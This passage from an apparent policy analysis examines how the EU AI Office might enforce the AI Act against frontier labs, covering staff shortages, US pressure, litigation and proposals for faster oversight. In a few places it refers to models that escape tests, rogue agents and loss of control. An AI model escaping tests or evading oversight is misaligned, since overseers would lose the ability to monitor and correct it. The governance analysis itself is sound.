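The most certain cause of delay is the extra work that the law already assigns to the AI Office. The Digital Omnibus gives the Office sole responsibility for AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. The Office therefore supervises products such as ChatGPT as well as the models behind them. It is also responsible for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Christoph warned in May that these tasks would worsen the staff shortage.

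The new tasks may also be more visible than the old ones. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. If a popular chatbot broke that ban, parents, newspapers and ministers would immediately demand action, whereas nobody outside an AI lab would complain about a model that had quietly taken over its research. With a small staff, the AI Office could easily spend a year on urgent cases and put off difficult questions about the models companies use internally in 2027. But supervising a product and its model together could save some effort, since both sets of questions go to the same company.

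American pressure on the EU is well documented, but there is less evidence that it works. In July the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said the EU would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. The Commission still sent its first requests under the AI Act a few weeks later, and it is now said to be preparing cases against two American companies. Trump's threats do not seem to have stopped these early steps, but they could matter more when the Commission has to decide on a large fine or a withdrawal.

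The US midterm elections in November have made this harder to predict. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and the EU hopes that a weaker Trump will make a global agreement on AI easier to reach, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that talks with Congress offered an opening but would take time. European officials might feel freer to enforce their rules, or they might go easy on American developers while they negotiate. As president, Trump can still threaten tariffs without waiting for Congress.

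Companies might keep their best models out of Europe. Mythos shows what this could look like, but it is weak evidence that regulation would be the reason. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that Anthropic decided against releasing the model because it feared people could exploit software vulnerabilities with it, a decision that did not single out the EU. Meta set a clearer precedent in 2024, when it said it would not offer a new set of Llama models in the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, although its main dispute was about data protection.

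An American company that stayed out of Europe would lose customers there, and competitors such as China's Moonshot could take them. In July Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, and developers on one blind coding leaderboard ranked it above GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, The Next Web reports. A delay of a few months is more likely than a permanent absence, but most of a capability jump could happen in those months, when the AI Office would have its weakest legal claim to information about the model. The Commission has promised a blueprint for structured access to frontier models, which might help if companies accept it before they have a product to sell in Europe.

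Litigation is the risk whose timing is hardest to predict, since no company has yet gone to court over a decision about its model. The first serious dispute will probably be about whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised that doubt about the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen said in October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Her statement suggests that the Commission will try to enforce them, but it does not bind a judge. A lawsuit could also make officials slower and more careful with every later case, because companies could cite an early ruling against the Commission in all of them.

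Companies often change their conduct before the Commission decides anything, which is the best reply to these worries. They do so because they want to sell in Europe and the possible fines are large. Christoph estimates that a fine of 3% of Alphabet's turnover would be more than €9 billion. Online platforms reacted this way to the first cases under the Digital Services Act, and OpenAI's last-minute training-data summary for GPT-5.2 fits this pattern.

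That reply is convincing for duties that cost a company little. Publishing a summary, improving a test environment or answering a letter on time is cheap compared with a fine of several hundred million euros. Pausing a model that does the work of thousands of researchers would cost far more, especially if the company believed its rivals would carry on. The threat of a fine will therefore probably get the AI Office better paperwork in 2027, but is much less likely to make a company slow down.

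### What could speed it up

Most of the proposals for faster oversight need no change in the law.

| Proposal | Who supports it | Does current law allow it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine requests to all Code signatories | Christoph | Yes, under Article 91 |
| Live data connections with a company | The Commission, in its procedural rules | Yes, for information it is already entitled to demand |
| Early use of the stronger powers, which would include interim measures | SaferAI and other groups, in a July 2026 letter | Yes; interim measures need urgency and an apparent breach |
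| Alerts or requests from the Scientific Panel | The Act provides for both | Yes, with 31 or 20 members in favour |
| An updated Code | The Act tells the AI Office to encourage reviews | Yes, but companies can refuse to sign |
| More staff | Pour Demain; Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament | Yes, if the EU budget pays for them |

Routine requests would probably help most for the effort involved. The August round of requests mostly skipped the companies already in informal contact with the AI Office. Christoph suggested asking every signatory how it was keeping its promises, so that questions became a normal part of supervision. Each quarter, the Commission could send the developers of the most advanced models the same short list of questions, asking when they finished training their most capable model, whether staff already use it, and how much of their research AI now does without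 human help.

Repeating the questions would make the answers easier to interpret. If a company said AI led a quarter of its research in March and three-quarters in June, it would have reported a jump, even if each answer was vague about the details. The Act does not mention standing requests, and a company might challenge an open-ended one as disproportionate, so it would be safer to send a new request every three months, each with its own stated purpose. If ten companies received it, officials would read 40 answers a year, which the present safety unit could manage.

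A live data connection would be much harder to set up than a quarterly letter and would produce far more data than the Office can now analyse. It makes most sense for a single model during an evaluation, or after an incident so officials can check whether the company's fixes are working.

The case for using the stronger powers early is partly about reputation. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI-risk nonprofit, told Soares that "the first three to six months" of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Six months from August ends at the start of February 2027. She wants the Commission to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no visible accident. Her advice suits the AI Office because it is short of staff, and an evaluation would be a good way to follow it. Interim measures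 would be a riskier first test, because companies can dispute their legal basis and the Commission would need evidence that it may not yet have.

An updated Code could fix the biggest gap in the reporting rules by requiring signatories to send their risk assessment to the AI Office when staff start relying on a model for research, instead of months later in the Model Report. The Commission cannot impose this on companies that refuse to sign, and a demanding revision might persuade some signatories to leave. The revision would also probably arrive too late for a model that companies start using in mid-2027.

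More staff would help with everything else on this list. Five members of the European Parliament from different parties, including Voss and Brando Benifei, warned the Commission in May 2026 that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. Voss had earlier argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people. Governments and Parliament can provide the money, but the experience of 2025 suggests that money alone will not bring people in quickly. To get help sooner, for the first half of 2027, the Commission could pay Scientific Panel members and outside experts to run a specific evaluation.

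### Would American rules fill the gap?

American rules could provide some of the information that the EU's rules miss, but mainly to American officials. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to send a state agency regular summaries, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. In 2027, these summaries could provide a warning well before a European Model Report. However, they are confidential, and the law does not require California to share them with the AI Office. At the federal level, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That would help with a model's last month inside the company, but not with the half-year before it. The Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July, would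 require developers to be able to slow or shut down their largest models. This would help in an emergency but would not give regulators advance warning of one. The EU and the United States both belong to an international network that develops shared methods for testing AI, where their officials can exchange information. Unless they also agree to exchange companies' confidential reports, the AI Office would still have to question the developers itself.
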